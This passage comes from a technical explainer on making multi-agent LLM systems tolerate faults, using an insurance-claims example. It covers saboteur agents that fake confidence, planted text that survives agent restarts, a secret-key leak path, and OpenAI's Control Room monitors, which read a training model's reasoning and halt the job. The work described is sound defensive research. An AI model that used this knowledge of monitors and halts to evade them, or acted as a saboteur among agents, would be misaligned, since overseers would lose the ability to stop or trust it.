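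Adding one saboteur to eight Qwen3-14B agents was enough to break agreement, although the theorem allows two in a group of nine. The saboteur rarely steered the others to an invalid number. Usually the agents ran out of time, which is the safer outcome for an insurer. The timeouts were avoidable because the saboteur had to send everyone the same message, so all the agents saw the same list of proposals. A fixed rule such as "take the median" would have brought them to the same number at once, though not always to one that a sound agent had started with.

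*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) seems to report the opposite. In its tests, groups of seven agents answered 70% to 90% of mathematics questions correctly even though six of the seven counted as Byzantine. But those six only ran a weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo, while the seventh ran GPT-4o-mini; they were not lying. Before any discussion, 63% to 71% of agents already had the right answer, so a typical group started with a correct majority. The test also had only ten questions.

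One explanation for the difference is that agents answering a mathematics question have information that the theorem doesn't assume. They can work out the answer, or at least recognise a good argument for it, whereas nobody can work out which number between 0 and 50 is right. Some results from Zheng and colleagues support this. On ten safety questions, the share of agents in a full mesh that were right rose from 27% to 74% after discussion, so a correct minority must have won over some of the others. In a star with a faulty hub, where the agents could not communicate with one another directly, the share rose only from 23% to 34%.

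*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test. Zheng and colleagues had also designed a protocol in which agents report how confident they are and adopt the answers of more confident neighbours. Lee and colleagues ran it with seven agents, three of which gave wrong answers and claimed complete confidence. The other four ran GPT-5.6-sol and, working alone, had solved every problem in a set of competition mathematics problems. After the exchange, the majority of those four was right on only 10% of the problems. When each agent judged its neighbours' answers itself and discarded the worst, the majority was right on 93.3%.

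Three faulty agents in seven is more than the theorem allows, so the ability to judge an answer seems to explain the result. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers agents that know only who said what. But the result gives little reason to have the agents discuss their answers. The four sound agents all had the correct answer at the start, so a simple vote at that point would have scored 100% with seven model calls, compared with 91 for the better protocol.

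The explanation doesn't account for everything, because the agents in the number game failed more often than not even without a saboteur, so they were also bad at coordinating. None of these experiments gave the same agents both a question they could work out and one they couldn't. The distinction is still useful to the insurer. Any agent with the policy can check whether it covers storm damage, but none can work out which day the claimant telephoned, so a signed record is better than a vote for establishing the date.

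### Voting on very small steps

Votes are easier to count on one small step than on a whole insurance claim, where two sound reports may differ in wording and in a dozen details. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that votes on each move of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made all of them without an error.

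Each call to the model receives the current position and produces a single move. The system repeats the call until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other, makes that move and goes on to the next position. It also throws away badly formatted replies instead of repairing them, because a mistake in the format can be a sign that the reasoning went wrong too. If the right move comes up with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong move, the right one wins the vote with probability

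1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

For a model that is right 99% of the time, a lead of three votes leaves about one error per million steps, so the whole puzzle would succeed only about a third of the time. A lead of four raises the chance of success to 99% and takes just over four votes per step. Each extra vote of lead divides the error rate by 99, so the number of votes needed grows slowly.

The formula holds only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. If the model is most likely to choose a wrong move in even one kind of position, more votes make failure more certain, as with the smudged scans. Meyerson and colleagues also took the division into steps as given, so the experiment tests whether models can carry out a long procedure, not whether they can plan one. They acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle, but they chose the puzzle to study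 reliability over very long tasks.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues at the AI company Lyzr, 2026) applies the method to office work such as checking invoices. Five agents running different models carry out each small task, and software groups answers that mean the same thing. If the vote is too close, the system adds more agents, up to 13. The paper reports 3.4 errors per million tasks with models that are each wrong 5% of the time.

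That figure was calculated from the formula for independent votes, not measured, and it is inconsistent with the paper's own numbers. Patel and colleagues put the correlation between errors of different model families at 0.08. With that value, their formula for correlated errors gives up to 4,000 errors per million. Even with independent errors, the system would miss its target, because it adds agents only when a vote is close. If the agents that err all give the same answer, the first five agents would reach a wrong majority of at least four to one on about 30 tasks per million, and the system would accept it. Close votes can also prompt human review. In one example, the agents split three to two over how serious a security problem was, which led a person to review it.

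Both systems need tasks whose steps can be defined in advance, where each step has one right answer and software can tell whether two answers match. Patel and colleagues therefore exclude creative and subjective work. They also exclude anything that needs a reply in under a second. In the claims system, reading an amount, looking up a deductible and subtracting one from the other all qualify. Deciding whether a roof shows storm damage or ordinary wear may not qualify, because experts could disagree. Five agents can vote on the amount and account for a proposed bank transfer, but the transfer itself doesn't qualify because the system must send the money only once.

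Splitting up the work also loses information if each agent passes on only a summary. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) estimates that every extra layer of agents loses almost half of the findings from the layer below. The estimate comes mainly from research agents, which mentioned a search result in their next turn only 57% of the time even when the search had returned just one. Some of those results were probably useless, so the loss of useful findings may be smaller. The paper also finds that fewer errors reach the top agent when there are more layers. MAKER avoids the loss of information because the position of 20 discs is short enough to hand over in full, while an assessor's reasons for doubting a claim are too long for that.

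### When agents talk before they vote

If three agents read a quote independently, but the second and third then see the first agent's answer and adopt it, the vote is unanimous and the error rate returns to a single agent's 10%. Unlike a shared blind spot, this conformity is created by the discussion itself. Using models from different developers does not prevent it if they all defer to the first answer.

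Lee and colleagues also tested the confidence protocol on 100 mathematics problems, using four strong agents, two weak ones and one that faked its confidence. In a full mesh, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 81% to 50%, while the weak agents' rose from 23% to 49%. This is an extreme case, because the protocol tells agents to adopt more confident answers. But accuracy also fell, more briefly, when agents judged the answers themselves. On 30 commonsense questions, agents running GPT-5 dropped from 83% to 67% after the first exchange and were back at 83% after the sixth.

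Premature agreement was also much more common in the failed discussions that Pitre and colleagues studied. Such exchanges are hard to represent in mathematical models of reliability. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) leaves general debate out of its main analysis because the messages are "soft, persuasive, and sometimes confidently wrong". The arithmetic of independent votes therefore doesn't apply to a vote that follows a debate, however many agents take part.

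Discussion can still be worthwhile, because an agent with a good argument can convince the others. The insurer can keep most of that benefit by collecting every agent's answer before any of them sees another's, then letting them discuss only the quotes they disagree on. The program should also keep the original answers, because a three-to-two split that became unanimous after discussion may still deserve review.

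Ghanem points out that a human reviewer who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is also no longer independent of it. A staff member who approves large payments should therefore read the amount from the roofer's quote and type it in before the screen shows what the agents found.

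## How can a system isolate a failed agent, recover and carry on?

Some faults will get past every reader, vote and approval. The insurer then has to contain them, keep serving other claimants and put right what went wrong. Suppose the following happens on the morning after a storm, when ten claims arrive every minute and each needs six lookups in the policy database:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The database slows down, and the coverage agent's lookups no longer return in time. |
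| 10:20 | Technicians switch to a backup copy and by mistake choose one from last year. Lookups are fast again, but many policies are out of date. |
| 10:29 | An alarm goes off because the system has stopped refusing claims on lapsed policies. It has already paid 60 claims, three of them to people who are no longer insured. |
| 11:30 | The correct database is running again. |

The incident starts as an omission fault and turns into a content fault. Most methods for handling it come from ordinary software, where engineers have relied for decades on timeouts, circuit breakers, separate compartments and supervisors. Published tests with language-model agents mostly cover resending lost messages and undoing completed actions.

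### Timeouts and retries

A timeout limits how long one part of a system waits for another. Without one, a single slow part can hold up everything that depends on it. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a working product in which a lead agent sends out several subagents to search the web and waits for all of them to finish, so one slow subagent can block the entire system. Anthropic accepted this at the time because it made the agents easier to coordinate.

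A time limit is harder to choose for an agent than for a database. A lookup that normally takes one second has almost certainly failed after ten, but an agent may need ten seconds for one claim and ten minutes for the next. A short limit cuts off agents that are working properly, and a long one delays the response to a fault. Designers can instead limit the time between an agent's tool calls, though an agent stuck repeating the same calls would stay within that limit.

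After a timeout, the obvious response is to try again. This works well when a message has simply got lost, as the tests by Zhou and colleagues showed. But retries multiply when several layers make them. Say the database client makes three attempts at each lookup, the coverage agent calls the client up to three times, and the orchestrator asks the coverage agent up to three times. A single lookup can then turn into

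3 × 3 × 3 = 27

calls to the database. With a ten-second limit on each call, the orchestrator waits four and a half minutes before it gives up. The language model can add a fourth layer, because an agent that learns of a failed lookup may reword the request and send it as a new one. A limit on attempts should therefore count all the calls made for one claim, however the agent words them.

The extra calls can keep the database overloaded after the original fault has gone. Suppose it can answer 100 lookups a minute and normally receives 60. A long queue builds up during the slowdown. Once the database is back at full speed, it answers the queued calls in order, but by then each caller has stopped waiting, counted the lookup as failed and sent another. At 27 calls per lookup, the database could receive 1,620 calls a minute. Even three attempts in a single layer would produce 180, which is still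 more than it can answer, so the queue keeps growing although nothing is broken. Engineers call this a metastable failure, and it usually lasts until someone reduces the load, for example by turning away new claims.

The usual precaution is to wait longer before each retry, perhaps one second, then two, then four, plus a random extra delay so that the callers don't all return at once. This gives the database time to recover from a short fault. During a long fault it only postpones the calls, because new claims keep arriving and each still makes its full number of attempts. Letting only one layer retry, and allowing, say, one retry for every ten first attempts, helps more. The database then receives at most 66 calls a minute and can clear its queue. Requests can also carry a deadline, so that the database discards those nobody is waiting for.

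Payments need another safeguard, because a retry can pay the claimant twice. An idempotency key is a fixed identifier that lets the bank recognize and discard a repeated request. Ordinary code should create the key from the claim, for example "claim 5127, payment 1", and save it before the first attempt, so that it stays the same however the agent words its request. The key should leave out the amount, because otherwise an agent that recalculates $7,400 as $7,450 gets a new key and pays twice. It should include the payment number as well as the claim number, so that the bank doesn't reject a legitimate second payment for damage that the roofer finds later.

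### Circuit breakers and wrong answers

A circuit breaker stops calls to a part that keeps failing, such as a database. While the breaker is closed, calls go through and it counts the failures. If, say, half of the last 20 calls fail, it opens and rejects every call immediately, which reduces the load on the database and keeps agents from waiting for it. After a minute, the breaker becomes half-open and lets one test call through. If that call succeeds, the breaker closes. Otherwise it opens for another minute.

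In the incident, the breaker opens shortly after 10:00 and works as intended for 20 minutes. At 10:20 its test call returns a policy in under a second, so the breaker closes and sends claims to the backup copy, which holds last year's data. The breaker reacts only to errors and delays, and the backup produces neither. For the same reason, it would not stop a language model's wrong answers.

Other signals can open the breaker when the answers are wrong:

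| Signal | What it would show here | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A test query with a known answer | The copy returns an old date for a test policy that staff change every morning | Covers only what someone thought to test |
| The age of the data | The newest entry is months old | Misses errors in fresh data |
| The rate of each outcome | Refusals for lapsed policies stop | Needs many claims |
| Disagreement with a second source | The accounts show no recent premiums from some of the claimants | The second source may share the fault |
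| Corrections by staff | Staff reverse more decisions than usual | Comes late |

A test query or a check on the data's age could have kept the breaker open at 10:20, before any claims went through. Outcome rates take longer to give a clear signal. If the system normally refuses 5% of claims because of a recently lapsed policy, a run of 60 claims without such a refusal has a probability of 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 5%, so an alarm set at 60 would often be false. A run of 90 has a probability of about 1%. At ten claims a minute, 90 claims take nine minutes, which is why the alarm in the example goes off at 10:29, but an insurer with 90 claims a week would need a week.

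Broad averages can hide the fault completely. Last year's copy also lacks the customers who have joined since, so the system wrongly refuses some of them, and the total number of refusals may hardly change. The insurer has to count refusals by reason to detect the fault.

Whatever signal the system uses should open the circuit breaker directly, because the filter built by Xie and colleagues had almost no effect when it could detect false claims but not act on them.

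### Keeping a fault in one compartment

Without a breaker, each claim could wait up to four and a half minutes for a lookup. At ten claims a minute, up to 45 would be waiting at once. If all the agents share a pool of 40 worker programs, the waiting claims fill it within four minutes. The system then cannot read new uploads, even though nothing is wrong with the reading agent.

Engineers can give each part of a system its own quota so that one failure doesn't use up the resources the other parts need, much as watertight compartments keep one leak from sinking a ship. If the coverage agent can use only 10 of the 40 workers, its failure still stops coverage checks but leaves 30 workers for everything else. Quotas on model calls and spending work the same way, and also limit the cost of an agent that repeats a step forever.

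Credentials and memory need the same division. If the coverage agent has its own tokens, the insurer can revoke them without disabling the other agents. If it also has its own memory, the other agents won't use what it recorded from the wrong database.

Compartments waste some capacity, because the coverage agent can't borrow idle workers on a busy day. They also fail when the parts share something nobody accounted for. Five agents with separate quotas will still stop together if they all depend on one account with a model provider and that account fails.

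### Carrying on with less, or stopping

While the coverage agent is cut off, the system can still read uploads and estimate repair costs, and staff can check the most urgent claimants' policies by hand. Decisions and payments have to wait for a coverage check. The orchestrator must never treat a missing check as a pass, even after its last retry.

Some designs let agents work around faults themselves. Anthropic reports that telling an agent that a tool is failing and letting it adapt "works surprisingly well", but the company gives no figures and combines the method with fixed retry rules and regular saved states. A research agent that can't open one website can usually find the same information on another. But a coverage agent might adapt by accepting the claimant's uploaded copy of the policy, which anyone could forge. The insurer should decide in advance which substitutes are acceptable.

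How much of the system to stop depends on whether a delay or a mistake would do more harm. Stopping payments for an hour delays 600 claims. Carrying on with last year's data would mean paying about 30 people who are no longer insured, roughly $222,000 in total if the average payment is $7,400, and turning away some newer customers. An hour's delay is clearly better here, but in a system that sends out ambulances, the delay could do more harm than the mistakes. Some actions can continue while payments stop, such as reading uploads, because reading one twice does no harm.

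Operators sometimes need to stop an agent completely. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) announced that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. *Control Room*, which OpenAI published earlier that month, describes the system, which tracks the jobs that use models across the company's research computers. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how it works. Monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of a model in training, and if they find a problem they can alert staff or pause the job. To stop a job, they send its identifier to Control Room. When the job next requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job may continue and refuses the request if it may not. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short time.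 OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate.

A second trigger is internet access, which can be detected without judging a model's reasoning. OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, it refuses all requests until it works again. This is the safe choice when the main worry is a dangerous model, but a fault in the halt system can then stop every job connected to it. OpenAI uses Control Room for research, where a false stop mostly delays experiments. OpenAI's public services have separate procedures for taking a model offline, according to 凤凰网. An insurer could similarly let a broken halt system block payments but not the reading of uploads.

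Even a fast halt can come too late to stop some payments. At ten claims a minute, the payment agent could send five or six transfers in 35 seconds. Cutting off a model's output also does not, by itself, stop a program the model has already started or recall a payment order that has reached the bank.

### Undoing completed steps

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state from which work can resume. Anthropic uses checkpoints because restarting a long research task is expensive and frustrates users. Resuming from a checkpoint is enough for a task that only reads web pages, but it cannot undo a booking or a payment.

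Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed a way to undo such steps in 1987, for long-running database operations. They called it a saga. Each step takes effect as soon as it finishes, and has a matching compensation that reverses it as far as possible. If *k* steps have finished when something fails, the system runs

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₖ, *C*ₖ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁,

where *T* stands for a step and *C* for its compensation. For an insurance claim, the saga might look like this:

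| Step | Compensation |
|---|---|
| 1. Reserve the money in the claims budget | Release it |
| 2. Book a roofer | Cancel the booking, perhaps for a fee |
| 3. Mark the claim as approved | Return it to "under review" |
| 4. Transfer the money | Ask for it back |
| 5. Email the claimant | Send a correction |

If the system can't mark the claim as approved, it cancels the roofer and then releases the money. Compensation runs in reverse order because later steps rely on earlier ones. If the system released the money first, another claim could use it up while the roofer still expected to be paid. The transfer and the email come last because the insurer can't really take them back, and by then most of the steps that could fail have already succeeded.

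Sagas have weaknesses even in ordinary software. Other parts of the system can see the intermediate results, so another agent may act on an approval that the system is about to withdraw. A compensation can also fail or cost money.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts the method to teams of language-model agents. The system stores each step's inputs, result, reasoning and compensating action outside the models. It also records which steps depend on which, so it can undo only the steps a failure affects. Separate agents, each with a short, specific brief, check new plans against the original requirements.

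One of their tests shows why the record must be kept outside the model. In it, Pat is driving two friends from Boston's airport to a wedding when an accident triples travel times around the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had Pat leaving for the airport after one o'clock, although Pat had already been there at 12:40. The model had lost track of what had happened and planned the trip again, a mistake that would pay a claim twice in the claims system.

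The evidence for *SagaLLM* is thin. It consists of four planning problems from March 2025, with results presented as worked schedules without success rates. None of the tests required undoing a real booking or payment. Chang and Geng write that only their system handled the accident correctly, but their results include a schedule by OpenAI's o1 that gets everyone to the wedding on time.

Someone also has to supply the compensations. *SagaLLM* uses a language model to write them when it sets up the workflow, according to *POLAR* (2026). *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) splits the job into finding the right compensating tool for each action and finding the inputs that tool needs. To cancel the roofer, for instance, an agent needs the booking number. In RAC's design, agents first retry, then compensate, and pass the failure on if neither works. For the few tools that move money, people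 can write and test the compensations in advance, so the system doesn't rely on a model in an emergency.

### Holding back what cannot be undone

A saga can put an irreversible step last, but it still carries out that step as soon as its turn comes. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats actions differently depending on whether the system can reverse or delay them. A hotel reservation goes through immediately, and the system cancels it if the task fails. A change to a local file stays in draft. An email or a bank transfer waits until the whole task is ready to be finalized, and meanwhile the agent receives only a notice that the action is queued.

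*Atomix* reports a test on 30 retail customer-service tasks with GPT-4.1. Every tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, such as a timeout or a reply lost after the action had taken effect. A run counted as a success only if it left no duplicates or half-undone changes. The *Atomix* method succeeded in 17 runs (57%), and going back to a checkpoint and replaying the work succeeded in 16. Six other set-ups, including sagas and no protection at all, succeeded in 0% to 7%. The researchers built simplified versions of the rival methods themselves, and the 30% fault rate is meant as a stress test, so the figures are little guide to ordinary operation.

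A test with emails that could not be recalled separated the methods more clearly. The table shows how often an email went out although the task behind it had failed or been cancelled:

| Method | Emails wrongly sent |
|---|---|
| No protection | 100% |
| Saga | 80% |
| Checkpoint and replay | 40% |
| *Atomix* | 0% |
| *Atomix*, with the email wrongly classified | 60% |

No compensating action can recall a sent email, and replaying the work sometimes sent it again. *Atomix* prevented both problems and let all 500 legitimate emails through. Two older methods also reached 0% but needed more code for each tool. The last row shows how much the results depend on the label a developer gives each action, so an insurer should check the label on its bank interface with particular care.

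Undoing one agent's work can also interfere with another's. Mohammadi and colleagues added faults to a simulation in which four agents worked on the same two orders, some cancelling an order while others changed its address. At a 30% fault rate, *Atomix* kept 65% of the results clean, compared with 24% for sagas and 17% without protection. A simple lock that made the agents take turns reached 62%. Agents waited about a tenth of a second for the lock in the simulation, and longer when a real model did the planning. The simple lock may be good enough for an insurer that handles each claim separately.

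This design cannot guarantee that two irreversible actions either both happen or both fail. If the bank accepts a transfer and the mail server then rejects the email announcing it, *Atomix* can only record that the transfer went through and report it to the operator. The transfer should therefore come before the email.

A second system, *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), delays outside actions until it has examined the whole task. In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log containing a secret key, summarises the log and posts the summary to a team channel. Each step looks reasonable, and only the path from the log to the channel reveals the leak. *Cordon* tracks that path, makes local changes in a shadow copy and holds outgoing actions in an outbox. It releases them only if the complete set passes its checks.

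*Cordon* stopped the forbidden action before it took effect in all 45 test workflows that led to one. Methods adapted from existing defences stopped 14. Undoing changes to files on the agent's own computer took about four milliseconds. Work resumed correctly in all 15 checks, though these came from only five scripted sequences. Once a message has left the outbox, *Cordon* can only help to audit what happened and compensate for it.

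These systems handle unfinished tasks better than ones completed incorrectly. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines a task as ready to be made final only if it meets all its conditions, and otherwise requires the system to reverse its effects or compensate for them. All 60 payments in the incident would have met their conditions, because the database listed the three lapsed policies as valid. *Atomix* leaves content checks to the developer.

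Delaying payments can make up for part of this. If the outbox held every payment for 30 minutes, none of the 60 would have left by 10:29, and the insurer could cancel them all without asking anyone for money back. Claimants would get their money half an hour later. A hold works only if no later step needs the result, so it suits the last step of a claim but is useless for a lookup in the middle.

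### Files, memory and spent permissions

At 11:30 the correct database is back, and staff have returned the three wrongly approved claims to "under review". But during those nine minutes the coverage agent saved the policies it looked up for reuse. When it reopens the three claims, it finds those policies in its memory and marks the policies as valid, which makes the corrected records wrong again. Its conversation history can cause the same error if it still contains the statement that a policy is valid.

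The insurer could restore the memory to 10:20 along with the files. That would remove the wrong entries, but also everything useful that the agents learned afterwards from other sources. If the system records where each entry came from, the insurer can instead delete only those that depend on lookups between 10:20 and 10:29. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory between tasks, recommends extending this record to outside actions. If every payment links back to the records that justified it, the insurer can search for the bad lookups and get a limited list of payments to check. Here the list has 60 payments, and the insurer can identify the three by repeating the lookup for each.

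Restoring only the agent's memory causes the opposite problem. If the payment agent goes back to its state at 10:15, it has no record of the transfers it made at 10:25 and may order them again. *Always-On Agents* adds that a restart can restore authority the agent has already used, such as a token for one payment. The bank's key and a list of used tokens must therefore stay outside whatever the insurer restores. Undoing a payment may also need authority that has since expired, in which case staff have to issue it again.

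Only 27 of the 435 works that the survey examined offered a way to return to an earlier state, and none tested whether an agent could undo external actions after its authority had lapsed.

### Restarting

Joe Armstrong's 2003 thesis, *Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors*, describes an approach to restarts that grew out of work on telephone exchanges. A part that meets an unexpected error stops instead of trying to repair itself. A separate supervisor detects the failure and starts a fresh copy from a known state. If the part fails too often within a set time, the supervisor stops restarting it and reports the failure to its own supervisor. In the claims system, the top supervisor would be a person.

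The approach depends on parts stopping when something is wrong and on fresh copies being free of the fault. Agents often meet neither condition. The coverage agent kept working for the whole nine minutes, and a new copy that reads the old memory inherits the error. In the *AgentWorm* tests, the planted text survived every restart. The supervisor therefore needs the same signals as the circuit breaker and a saved state from before the fault. It should also be an ordinary program, because an orchestrator that runs on a language model can itself need restarting.

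Resuming from the latest saved state, as Anthropic's research system does, preserves the most work but may bring back the fault. In the incident, the latest safe state is the one from just before 10:20. Without a record of when the wrong data came in, the insurer would have to guess which state was safe.

Repairs can go wrong too, as the switch to the backup copy did. *POLAR* describes a system called STRATUS, in which agents make repairs in small batches and keep a list of what they have done. After each batch, the system measures how severe the problem is. If the repair has not helped, an undo agent reverses the batch. The method depends on measuring the right thing. At 10:20 the errors and delays disappeared, so a system that judged severity by them would have counted the switch to last year's database as a successful repair.

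Once the cause is gone, the insurer can test the restored coverage agent on old claims with known decisions, then on a small share of new claims that staff also check. Anthropic also shifts work gradually from old versions of its agents to new ones, running both side by side because agents may be in the middle of a task at any moment. After a fault, however, the insurer can't let the old version finish its tasks and must first return those tasks to a safe state.

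Work that builds up during a pause can cause another failure when it resumes. On March 4, 2026, several OpenAI models had errors and delays for about 30 minutes after a circuit breaker ended a pause in part of the software that assigns computers to models. During the pause, other programs had kept adding changes to the queue, based on information that was going out of date. When the pause ended, the changes all ran at once and took many of the computers out of service. OpenAI said it would prevent such queues from running in large batches and make it easier to see when a breaker is open. The fault was in ordinary infrastructure software and did not involve agents, but a queue of insurance claims could cause the same kind of failure.

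By 11:30 more than 800 claims are waiting for a coverage check. Each needs to be reviewed again before it goes through, because the claimant may have withdrawn it or staff may have settled it by hand. New claims use 60 of the 100 lookups the database can answer each minute. The remaining 40 are enough for six or seven waiting claims a minute, so the insurer needs about two hours to clear the queue without causing another overload.

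## How can failure tolerance be tested before deployment?

The insurer could have found some of these weaknesses before the storm by deliberately slowing down a copy of the policy database and watching what the agents did. Engineers call this fault injection. They run a task normally, run it again with one fault added and nothing else changed, and trace the fault's effects through the system. The method began with simulated hardware and memory faults. Some companies now use it on their live services, where it is called chaos engineering. A claims system needs a safer setting, with old claims, copied databases and a dummy bank interface that moves no money.

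### Comparing each run with a fault-free twin

Suppose the insurer replays 100 old claims whose correct payments it knows. The system settles 80 correctly without a fault and 60 when one message goes missing. The lost message did not cause all 40 failures, because about 20 claims go wrong anyway. Zhou and colleagues therefore count only tasks whose fault-free twin succeeded:

loss = (tasks that succeed without the fault but fail with it) / (tasks that succeed without the fault).

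If 58 of the 80 claims still succeed, the loss is 22/80 = 27.5%. (The other two successes are claims that failed without the fault.)

This result still includes chance variation, because a language model can get the same claim right in one run and wrong in the next. If every claim had an 80% chance of success in every run, a fault with no effect would still appear to cause a loss of about 20%. A second fault-free run shows how large this variation is. If 8 of the 80 claims fail in that run, ordinary variation accounts for about 10 of the 27.5 percentage points.

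Testers also have to confirm that each injected fault took effect. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), two of the four fault types took effect in only 71% and 74% of trials, although the researchers had attached them to tools that the task required. Counting the other trials as faults the agents survived would have made the agents look more fault-tolerant than they were. The fault-free runs should pass through the injection software too, set to change nothing, so that the software's side effects aren't mistaken for effects of the fault.

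### Six measures and a misleading winner

A test should report several measures together, because a design can do very well on one of them while being useless. Suppose a tester adds a zero to the recorded amount in 100 claims, all of which the unprotected system settles correctly without the fault. These invented results compare three designs:

| Measure | What it counts here | No protection | Stops everything at any doubt | Second reading of the quote |
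|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | Claims settled correctly | 4 | 0 | 85 |
| Spread | Later agents that use the wrong amount, out of three | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Silent-failure rate | Claims paid wrongly with no alarm | 96 | 1 | 3 |
| Time to containment | Typical time until nothing else uses the wrong amount | Not contained | 2 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Blast radius | Everything the fault affects | 96 wrong payments | 1 wrong payment, all other claims held up | 3 wrong payments |
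| Cost | Model use, plus $40 for each claim that staff take over | $0.50 per claim | $40.10 per claim | $5.60 per claim |

The design that stops everything has the least spread, the fewest silent failures and the fastest containment, but it settles no claims. Running the same test without the planted error would show this weakness more clearly. Suppose that in this run it settles only 20 of the 100 claims, while the design with a second reading settles 97. The insurer could get most of the first design's benefits by switching the system off. AGrail, one of the defences that Xie and colleagues tested, had a milder form of this problem.

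Testers should measure the silent-failure rate as a share of all runs. As a share of failures, the rate would be 1% for the design that stops everything and 20% (3 of 15) for the second reading, because the second reading turned most of the other failures into successes.

The observed blast radius is only a minimum, because a faulty agent may be able to do things it didn't do in the test. Even if 300 planted errors lead to no wrong payments, the true rate of wrong payments per planted error could still be about 1%, since a 1% rate would produce none in 300 trials about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

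### What three testing tools found

Three tools show how much the results depend on where testers introduce the fault. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) disturbs the agents and the messages between them. AgentChaos (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*) disturbs the replies that agents get from the company running the model. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) disturbs tools and rewords the user's request.

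| Tool | Systems | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| MAS-FIRE | Three agent teams with two models | 15 fault types, 815 tasks |
| AgentChaos | Four agent teams and one single agent with four models | 65 fault settings, seven benchmarks |
| ReliabilityBench | Two designs for a single agent with two models | 20 tasks, 1,280 runs |

MAS-FIRE mainly scores a team of agents on how many of the tasks it solves without a fault it can still solve with one. MetaGPT, a team of programming agents, still solved more than 93% of them when messages were repeated, went in circles or reached the wrong agents, because ordinary code filtered those messages out. When another model replaced facts with plausible falsehoods, MetaGPT solved only 45% when running on GPT-5 and 23% on DeepSeek-V3.

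Plans that could not be carried out reduced MetaGPT's score to as little as 44%, while Table-Critic kept at least 89%. Jia and colleagues credit Table-Critic's judge, which can send work back for correction. But MetaGPT wrote programs and Table-Critic answered questions about tables, so the difference may come partly from the tasks. Each task ran only once per condition, so luck could also have affected the results, especially for Camel, a team that solved only 33% to 38% of its shopping tasks even without a fault.

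MAS-FIRE also ran the experiment on unconditional trust mentioned earlier, in which GPT-5 did far worse than DeepSeek-V3. It told Table-Critic's judge to accept another agent's answers without checking them, then planted errors in those answers. GPT-5 followed the instruction, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it. Developers normally want a judge to follow instructions, so the result is a better argument for protecting those instructions from tampering than for choosing a less obedient model.

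AgentChaos injects faults into replies on their way from the model provider, so it works with many existing systems without changes to their code. It can replace a reply with an error, delay it past the time limit, empty it, cut it short, garble it or put it in the wrong format. Each fault can affect the text or the tool calls, and can occur once, on every call, on 30% of calls or on the first three calls. These options give 48 settings (6 × 2 × 4). Eight more settings combine or imitate other faults, and nine vary the fault's position.

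With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one set of programming problems, these faults lowered the success rate of MapCoder, a pipeline of agents, by an average of 48.6 percentage points. The other three systems lost 18 to 24 points. In the project page's figures, MapCoder lost the most with all four models, but the order of the other three systems changed. One of them, EvoMAC, lost the least with Claude and the second most with each of the other models. These figures contradict the page's claim that the ranking is the same for all four models.

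*AgentChaos* found that cutting replies short did the most damage, yet automatic diagnosis identified this fault with only 4.3% accuracy. *AgentCheck* (2026) also found quiet faults harder to handle. Single agents passed about nine in ten tests when a tool failed openly, but only about half when it returned bad data.

ReliabilityBench also repeats each task, which matters to anyone who runs the same kind of task every day. Gupta ran each task twice per setting with two old models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Rewording the request lowered Gemini's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%.

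The results for tool faults are less certain. ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and acting, recovered from 38 of 47 faults. Reflexion, which adds a step where the agent reviews its own failures, recovered from 35 of 52. The gap could easily be chance. Gupta also names rate limits, where a service refuses further calls for a while, as the most harmful fault, but the evidence is 75 successes in 80 runs, compared with 77 for a mixture of faults.

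### Predicting the spread from single agents

Testing every fault in every arrangement of agents would take many runs. REPA, a method published in November 2026, uses measurements of the individual agents to predict how strongly an error will affect the final answer. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ran the same questions with and without a planted error. A language model then scored how much each agent's input and output had changed, with separate scores for factual errors, invented content, faithfulness to the source and relevance to the task.

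For each agent *v*, REPA estimates two tables of numbers. *A*ᵥ describes how changes in the material and messages the agent receives combine into a change in its input, and *M*ᵥ describes how that becomes a change in its output:

change in output = *M*ᵥ × *A*ᵥ × changes in what the agent receives.

The prediction starts at the planted error and goes through the agents in order, using each predicted output to calculate the next input. With a single score, the tables shrink to ordinary numbers. Suppose a planner passes on 0.8 of a change to two workers, each worker passes on 0.5 of what it receives, and the final answer takes up 0.6 of the first worker's change and 0.3 of the second's. The predicted change in the answer is

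0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.36,

or about a third of the original. The model by Xie and colleagues gave every agent the same transmission rate, whereas REPA lets one agent dampen an error that another would amplify.

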